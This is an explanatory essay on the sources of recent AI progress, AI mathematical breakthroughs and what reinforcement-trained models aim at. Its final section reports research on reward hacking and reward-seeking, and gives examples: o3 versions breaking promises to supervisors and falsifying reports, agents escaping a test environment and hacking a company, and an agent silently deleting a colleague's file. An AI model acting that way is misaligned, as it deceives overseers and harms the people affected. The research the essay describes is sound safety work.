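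Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That seems right if the credit includes the longer answers that the training made useful. The 22-point gain also includes any other improvements OpenAI made after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, because GPT-5.2's base had about the same loss as GPT-4's.

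GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which could hide some improvement in the base model. The difference doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, because all three use the newer method.

### Base models improve again

OpenAI's base models then began to improve much faster. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, this means the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about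 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one draws the lines.

This contradicts the common view in 2025 that pretraining had stopped producing gains and reinforcement learning had replaced it as the main source of progress. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) draws the same conclusion from the figures. The long flat stretch before 2026 may reflect problems at OpenAI more than limits of pretraining. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's loss supports this explanation, because it kept falling before 2026 and its decline has sped up less obviously since.

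Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the test text, which is code. Recent models train on more code, so they may have improved on code in particular. Vladimir Ivanov ran a similar check on openly available models and found that measuring loss on code, web pages or a mixture made little difference.

Ivanov's study also comes closest to a number for the share of progress that doesn't come from pretraining. In Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, the data are 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula of the form

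index = *a* + *b* × (loss of the base model) + *c* × (release date)

fits their scores well. The number *c* is how much a model gains per year with an equally good base, and it came out at 6.9 points. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace was possible without lower loss. The margin of error runs from 35% to 75%.

That 52% covers everything developers do after pretraining, including distillation and longer answers, not just reinforcement learning. The study includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

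Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026 to match the drop in loss. Scores should have risen sharply then if lower loss meant proportionally better models. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this ability and on the base model in different proportions over time. If so, reasoning training could have raised the scores while pretraining stood still, and better base models could have contributed more afterwards. METR published this hypothesis as an unfinished note. The index may also be bad at registering improvements near the top of its range.

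Pachocki describes the other methods as "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, while Kaplan points to large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. They were also arguing about policy. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan worries that such limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Their data conflict less than their emphasis suggests. Reasoning training produced most of OpenAI's gains for about two years, and then pretraining became a major source of improvement again.

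### Epoch AI's forecast

In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI predicted that reinforcement learning would help most with "pure reasoning tasks", and that AI would become superhuman at these first. Such tasks draw on knowledge found in pretraining text and have answers that a program can check easily. Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. It expected agents that reliably operate a computer to come significantly later, because feedback on such work is slow and expensive. In video editing, for example, nobody has a quick way to score each decision.

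Mathematics did come first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026 and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Famous proofs alone don't fulfil the forecast, which requires an AI to prove or disprove arbitrary statements within 30 days more reliably than any single mathematician.

Computer use followed sooner than the essay's "significantly later" suggested. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on a desktop computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Vellum. It scored 59.3% on a similar test, Agents' Last Exam. The model still fails many of these tasks, and a company would hesitate to give it an employee's whole job. OpenAI says it gave the model targeted training for professional environments. Epoch AI was probably right that what reinforcement learning can teach depends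 on how easily results can be checked, but probably too pessimistic about how much office work companies could turn into tasks with checkable results.

The essay argued that reasoning models were unlikely to disrupt existing trends in AI development. It described them as a continuation of earlier innovations, each of which had let AI take on more tasks without fundamentally changing how companies divide their computing between training and use.

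### Why nobody can divide the credit exactly

According to Epoch AI, heavier reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other in 2024. Three of the four measures of progress it examined accelerated around that time. The fourth, based on a programming test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, did not. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions, which fits the idea that this training helps most with the kinds of tasks it includes.

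The methods also improve each other's results. A better base model solves hard problems more often, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. Training then makes long answers worth the extra computation. Reinforcement learning can also improve pretraining, because companies can add correct solutions written by one reasoning model to the pretraining text of the next. Epoch AI thought this might explain why the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 did so well on AIME. Some of the apparent progress in pretraining may therefore have come from reinforcement learning.

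A company could measure these effects by taking base models from several years, training each with several amounts of the same reinforcement learning, and testing them all with the same limits on answer length. Three base models and three amounts of training would produce nine trained models, each tested at several lengths. This would be very expensive with the largest models, but smaller versions would show how much each change improves results when the others are held fixed. The results still wouldn't give a single correct percentage for each method, because a gain that needs both training and longer answers can't be credited to either alone.

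## The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026

In 16 months, AI systems went from school olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis. A proof that nobody had found before can't have been in a model's training data, so these results are unusually good evidence of what the systems can do. They are harder to use as evidence about reasoning models because the systems differed so much. One was a single model without a proof checker, another used about 10,000 agents, and the Riemann proof came from a mathematician and a model working together.

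### The 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for gifted high-school students, who write full proofs for six problems. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental language models had each solved the same five problems, just enough for a gold medal. A program can't mark such proofs by comparing them with an answer key, as it can with AIME answers.

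Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of progress, mostly because of bad luck in the difficulty of the problems. The five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. No problem fell in between, so the contest couldn't measure a moderate improvement.

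In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus and Ernest Davis called the results impressive but complained that neither company had given much detail about its system. One open question was whether the systems chose among several attempts. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* points out that models often write several solutions and grade them to pick the best. If the medal-winning systems did this, they used explicit search, with the model scoring its own solutions. The medals therefore don't show whether one chain of thought was enough.

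### Unit distance and other counterexamples

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with a spacing of one unit has 180 such pairs. With enough points, a finer grid has more. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, a point in the middle has 12 others one unit away instead of four, because 3² + 4² = 5². For nearly 80 years, mathematicians believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like grids. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Even Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*.

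Quanta Magazine describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that solved the problem in one shot. When the magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean had verified the model's work, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. If his account is right, this is the best evidence for what a reasoning model can do by itself, since nobody has reported that a proof checker, a team of agents or a mathematician guided it.

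Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Nearly every mathematician also builds on earlier work, though, and Gowers thought no human should get credit for the solution.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that a map moving points according to polynomial formulas can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to Fortune (2026), the new map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Checking the map takes only ordinary algebra, although finding it was hard.

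OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called them extraordinarily impressive but noted that almost all of the most famous problems had been settled by counterexamples rather than proofs. This pattern may suggest that models are good at finding unusual objects and worse at building theories.

Gowers warned that this distinction can be hard to draw. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is some number *N* beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. One could therefore say that he found a counterexample to the claim that no such *N* exists, but nobody would describe his theorem that way, because all the difficulty lies in proving the result for large numbers.

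He also argued that models couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have let them produce far more results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly, and eight weeks later models did produce far more results.

### From 10,000 agents to one prompt

OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, with a second version in Lean. Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that the company ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, usually with tools. If every agent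 ran the whole time, together they did about a century of continuous work.

This makes the proof weaker evidence about any single chain of thought. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one in 10,000 chance of success, at least one succeeds 63% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if the agents shared their findings, but the group could still do much better than its average member.

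The origin of the method is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof with Alpöge, and says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

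On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model. The average one took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Such a result may still have taken several attempts, because a company can send the same prompt many times.

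The model had tried about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the number of results at 372, which would be a success rate of about 9% if each result solved one problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström counts 722 manuscripts, or 18% on the same assumption. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so these rates don't indicate poor performance as they would on an exam.

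Many of the results were proofs of general statements, so the idea that models mainly find counterexamples looks much weaker than it did in August. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient program can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method on a whole group of optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the model had invented a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the two codes researchers in the area had used. She still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

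Another result answered a question that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, about whether a quantum computer with the right outside help can carry out any operation efficiently. Most experts had expected the opposite answer, so the model did more than fill in arguments for a claim already accepted in the literature.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, but it can also be stated in terms of primes. The number of primes up to *n* is approximately the sum of 1/ln(*x*) for every whole number *x* from 2 to *n*. Up to a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and this estimate is off by only about 38,000. In these terms, the hypothesis is that the error always stays within roughly √*n*, which is a million here. Counting primes can't prove that this holds for all *n*.

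AI systems reached this point in stages. Anthropic reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked to earlier in 2026, but found a new result about the zeta function in the attempt. One of OpenAI's October results showed that the relevant zeros lie within 3/8 of the line where Riemann thought they all were. This limits the error to roughly *n*^(7/8), a much weaker bound than *n*^(1/2) but enough for most of the consequences that number theorists wanted.

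On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalisation. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his statement on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. The proof derives from an argument that settles an easier version of the hypothesis by using multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and here Claude got ahead of Alpöge by proposing to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain was surprisingly long, with √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*.

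Alpöge's timeline starts with a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November. OpenAI's model therefore seems to have contributed to the proof, as did Alpöge and Claude.

The published version is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so nobody had read the proof when mathematicians accepted it. They relied on programs instead, as the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted. Several separately written programs then checked the raw proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

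Claude probably didn't exploit a bug in Lean, although people had found several during the year with the help of AI. All the checkers would have had to share the same flaw, which is unlikely because they were written in different languages. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

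### Marcus, Aaronson and Deep Blue

Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the October release couldn't be interpreted. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or whether the two had worked back and forth. In the second case, Lean would be part of the reasoning and not only a filter for bad proofs. He thought the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would work nowhere else. He also said that the failure rate was unknown, although OpenAI published figures on the number of problems attempted.

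Marcus (2026) was more definite in November. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. People had said that Deep Blue would change the world, but its methods proved of little use outside chess. Marcus expected the same here, mainly because Alpöge had guided Claude extensively and the pair had depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which hundreds or thousands of people had spent years building.

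Both points are fair for the Riemann proof. They work less well for the other results:

| Result | System | Proof checker | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | Experimental language models, few details disclosed | None reported | None reported |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | One general-purpose model | None, according to Bubeck | None reported |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About 10,000 agents | Lean | Disputed |
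| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | Mostly one agent and one prompt per result | Lean for many results, role in the search unclear | Little beyond the prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude | Lean | Extensive |

Quanta Magazine also treats the Riemann proof as an exception, because the other recent results don't seem to have needed an expert to guide the model. At least one result in the table lacks each of Marcus's two ingredients, so neither is necessary for solving famous problems, though one or both may have been necessary for the Riemann proof.

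Another weakness of the comparison with Deep Blue is that Deep Blue could only play chess, while the unit distance result came from a general-purpose model. Marcus's prediction may still come true, because a general-purpose model can still owe its best results to one kind of training. But the model would then fail in other fields for a different reason than Deep Blue did.

Two days after the Riemann proof was released, Marcus also wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques coming out of it. In March, Terence Tao had said that mathematicians value such problems because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge claims to have found such a connection, but an expert told Quanta that his short note reads as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. *A claimed proof of the Riemann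 Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Nobody can say how new the ideas are until people extract them from the code.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He added a note explaining that the title was a joke after readers accused him of insulting language models. In September he had already lost patience with what he called a "shell game", in which people dismiss each achievement and name another that would impress them (Aaronson, 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). The joke is an argument against the claim that a language model only recombines familiar sequences of words, but not against Bender's claim about meaning, because she never thought that performance on a test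 could settle that. Aaronson also says that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain the proof for themselves, which he expects to take years.

### Novelty and long arguments

Kambhampati's description of language models as approximate retrievers was hard to refute with benchmark scores, because similar problems might have been in the training text. The October results make it much harder to defend. The steps may all have been familiar, and Quanta Magazine reports his view that models learn what steps look like and stitch them together into something that a checker can then verify. But if stitching can prove the Unique Games Conjecture with a code that a specialist finds alien, calling it stitching no longer implies much of a limit on what models can do. The results also make it much harder to defend Chollet's 2023 claim that a language model couldn't put together a new procedure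 when no stored one fitted.

The Riemann proof is also the most extreme test so far of LeCun's argument that errors compound. Every line of a Lean proof has to be valid, so his formula ought to apply. With an error rate of one in a million per line, the chance of writing 17.4 million correct lines in a row is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^17,400,000 ≈ e^(−17.4)

or about one in 36 million. What saves the system is that Lean rejects an invalid line and the model can try again. Suppose that a tenth of all attempts at a line fail, but the model gets ten independent tries at each. All ten fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and the chance of getting stuck anywhere in 17.4 million lines is then under 0.2%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a valid line can still lead nowhere, so this only illustrates why a checker makes such a difference.

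This fits the studies that followed Apple's puzzles, in which models did far better once they could run code. LeCun was therefore wrong if he meant that no system built around an autoregressive model could produce a very long valid argument. The evidence for a model with no outside help is the unit distance proof, which is far shorter but still shows that errors don't ruin every argument of research length.

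### Does the success depend on checking?

Marcus and Kambhampati both link the progress in mathematics to how easy the results are to check. This could mean that a model needs a checker while it works, or checkable problems while it trains.

The unit distance proof counts against the first claim. The second claim is harder to test because OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose enough about their training. It is plausible, since RLVR requires a way to check answers, but that doesn't mean the resulting ability is useful only where answers can be checked.

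By late November, according to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but several without one had been withdrawn. Trusting the models' unchecked proofs is therefore risky. Lean would have caught the same mistakes before publication, so the withdrawals don't show that the models reason worse without it.

The writing is more telling, since a proof checker ignores it. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out its approach, and many of its citations were irrelevant. The model had done superbly at the part that Lean could check but had explained it badly. OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases. But when Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what one component of the proof achieved, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered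 across the paper. At least some of the trouble may have been that nobody had trained or prompted the first model to explain its work well.

However, there is also evidence that Claude has some habits of a good researcher, which would be useful in fields without proof checkers. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but it can't identify which step is worth trying, and Claude's idea about the chain of theta lifts was a judgement about what to try. Anthropic says that after failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude volunteered to write up its other findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. But training on checkable problems can also reward good judgement indirectly, because better choices lead to more correct proofs. It is unclear how well such judgement would hold up where results are never confirmed.

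People have mostly offered predictions about AI's abilities outside mathematics. Williams imagines a world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) expects the ability to carry over to AI research, which he thinks has much in common with mathematics. The prospect frightens him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

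Yudkowsky accepts Marcus's distinction between work that can be checked and work that can't, but they disagree about how much falls into each category. Marcus mentions medicine, business and robotics as fields where formal checks are hard to come by, while Yudkowsky warns that the testable part of the world is already large enough to be dangerous. Companies can also enlarge that part by finding ways to check more kinds of work. That makes models more useful, but it isn't evidence that skill in mathematics transfers to other fields.

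Some older criticisms don't depend on this argument. The proofs don't show whether a model can learn a new subject from a few examples, as a student does. Before it saw these problems, each model had trained on far more text than a person could read, and Alpöge and Claude could also draw on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics. The results are also little evidence of whether a system can model the physical world, which LeCun thinks it has to do before it can plan well. A failed step in a proof uses little computation, and the model can start again from exactly the same place, whereas a robot that has dropped a glass can't return to the moment before it fell.

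## From predicting text to earning reward: what the models aim at

People who worry about dangerous AI want to know what reasoning models aim at, as well as how they perform on proofs and puzzles. Before o1, one argument against worrying was that a language model only imitates text and has no goals of its own. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to get results, which might undermine this argument even if the network's architecture stays the same.

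### The imitation argument

The pseudonymous writer janus made the best-known version of the argument in the 2022 essay "Simulators", about models such as GPT-3. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, compared these models to the laws of physics, which determine what a thief does next as well as where a falling rock lands, but aren't themselves dishonest. Similarly, a language model can continue a thief's monologue without wanting to steal anything, and may write as a saint in response to the next prompt.

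Alexander retells janus's story of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. On janus's account, the model was completing a text the first time, not trying to answer the question, and a dumb answer was a likely continuation.

This is reassuring if the danger comes from an AI that pursues one goal in every situation, but less so if someone asks the model to simulate a dangerous agent and connects the output to real tools. Alexander acknowledged that a simulated agent could do harm. He also thought chatbot training fit this view, because punishing a model for playing bad characters makes it play good ones, until it plays only a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Reinforcement learning would then select a character the model had already learned from text.

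But janus's idea was about models trained purely to predict text, as *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* points out. It did not cover models that were then trained for thousands of steps with rewards for solving problems.

### What a reward can change

Suppose a base model cheats in 1% of its attempts at programming tasks, by writing code that just prints the expected test outputs. If 1% of similar human-written solutions do this, pretraining gives the model no reason to do it more often. A reward for passing the tests does. Say that cheating passes 90% of the time and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If a program keeps only the passing attempts and the model learns to match them, the proportion that cheat becomes

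(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 2.9%

Each round triples the odds of cheating. The model cheats 21% of the time after three rounds and 71% after five, although it has gained no new abilities. If the tests caught the cheating, the same procedure would make cheating rarer.

In *o1 is a bad idea* (November 2024), the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski argued that relying more on reinforcement learning brings back the old problem that developers may have to specify exactly the right values to avoid a catastrophe. He also thought o1 was harder to understand than GPT-4, whose written reasoning was, in some sense, how it arrived at its answer.

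In a reply on the Alignment Forum, one commenter wrote that models trained to reason aloud could be safer than models that reason in internal states nobody can read, provided that the reasoning they write out stays faithful under reinforcement learning. The commenter thought it could stay faithful but might not by default.

Another reply is that reinforcement learning still starts from a model shaped mostly by human text. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the behaviours a model already has influence which ones training amplifies. In the example above, if cheating started at one attempt in 100,000, it would reach only 0.24% of attempts after five rounds. Six more rounds would bring it to 64%, so a good starting point may only delay a bad habit. It can also prevent one, because in practice the training program might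 never sample a cheat.

Experiments give some support to both sides. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real tasks. They found that learning to cheat could lead to other serious misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result with the open models Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Both learned to cheat on coding tasks and sometimes cheated elsewhere, but they also missed obvious shortcuts.

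A commenter on that post suggested that the pretraining text now describes coding agents that cheat without being malicious, so reinforcement learning may make a model more like those agents. If so, the reward makes the model cheat and the pretraining text influences how else its behaviour changes, but nobody has tested this properly.

### Whose preferences does the model follow?

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a model is trying to please its grader, the program or model that scores its work. A model that wants a high score and a model that wants to help the user will both write good code if the grader rewards good code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the first kind a reward-seeker and found a way to separate the two:

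1. Choose a coding habit with no right answer, such as using single or double quotation marks.
2. Generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers in which graders reward double quotation marks but users prefer single ones. Fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of double quotation marks from the first copy's.

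If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would produce a negative gap. The researchers mostly reported the gap in log-odds, which makes it easier to compare habits with very different starting rates.

Each part of the design solves a practical problem. When the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that others wanted the same thing. When the preferences were in the prompt instead, models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised the test and submitted code in the users' preferred style.

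Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to four versions of o3 saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three habits, six pairs of parties and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

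On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. When two of the others conflicted, such as users and leadership, the gap changed little. If later versions had just learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish the task. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents in which the two preferences are swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

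| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect was to make it honest after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

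The method also worked on models whose habits the researchers knew in advance. Redwood Research had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks. On one habit, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for this copy and 33 for the original. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

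### How far the o3 result goes

All four versions came from one training run, and OpenAI's customers never used them. Most of the tasks were short. In two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was small and the evidence was mixed. Fine-tuning might have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. Their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

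In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made a first attempt to reproduce the finding on another model and found no such effect. The model was Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the amount or kind of training. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and they warned that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup.

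There is other evidence that some models track their graders. OpenAI describes late versions of o3 reasoning so elaborately about tests and training in their chains of thought that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

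Newer models may be harder to describe this way. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Bronson Schoen, a coauthor of the o3 study, thinks the most important cases to understand are those where these agents did not act like simple reward-seekers. He points out that o3 was almost certainly not trained in groups, while newer models presumably are.

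### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait can be anything found in some of a model's attempts but not others, such as cheating or reasoning about the grader. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

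*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If *z* is the trait and *r* the reward,

change in average *z* = Cov(*r*, *z*) / average *r* + transmission

The first term is selection, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward. The second term covers changes in the trait itself as the model learns. In the cheating example, the covariance is 0.0059 and the average reward is 0.306, so selection adds 1.9 percentage points and raises cheating from 1% to 2.9%, as before.

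A trait can spread during training without causing the reward, as long as it occurs more often in successful attempts. A harmless gene can spread in the same way because it sits next to a useful one. The paper tracked three patterns of internal activity while a model trained on the GSM8K word problems. Each pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of the pattern's change, but not with the exact amount.

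Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of training computation, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. To illustrate why with made-up numbers, suppose each kind of task has its own useful trick, which starts at odds of 1 to 100 relative to the model's default approach. Reasoning about the grader works equally well on every task but starts at odds of 1 to a million. Each round of training doubles the odds of whatever worked.

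With 20 rounds on a single kind of task, the trick remains much more common than reasoning about the grader, because the odds of both double 20 times and the trick started far ahead. With one round on each of 20 kinds of task, the odds of each trick double only once, to 2 to 100. The odds of reasoning about the grader double 20 times, increasing about a millionfold, and the model now does it about half the time.

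*Physics of RL* reached the same conclusion earlier, using a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant, but with enough variety this can happen even from a low starting probability.

These calculations assume that reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly between tasks and earns as much reward as the local tricks. The bigger problem is that honest strategies can also work on every task. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* observed, arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Reading the instructions carefully would generalise too. Varied training should therefore favour general strategies, and whether reward-seeking beats the honest ones depends on how often the grader rewards something the developer didn't want.

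Still, companies have been moving in the direction that the framework warns about. Epoch AI notes that they have expanded the range of training tasks since o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding. It also cites a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year.

### Cheating rates

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

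| Model | Runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in their base models, training tasks, grader quality and safety training, and Gray Swan didn't compare any model with itself before reinforcement learning. OpenAI relies heavily on this training and has the lowest rates here, but METR had reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model in one of METR's test setups.

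The wording of the task also affects how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity problems. Strict instructions and warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% without retraining, though they made four models cheat more. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its own figures show what its detection tool found and aren't an absolute claim about any model.

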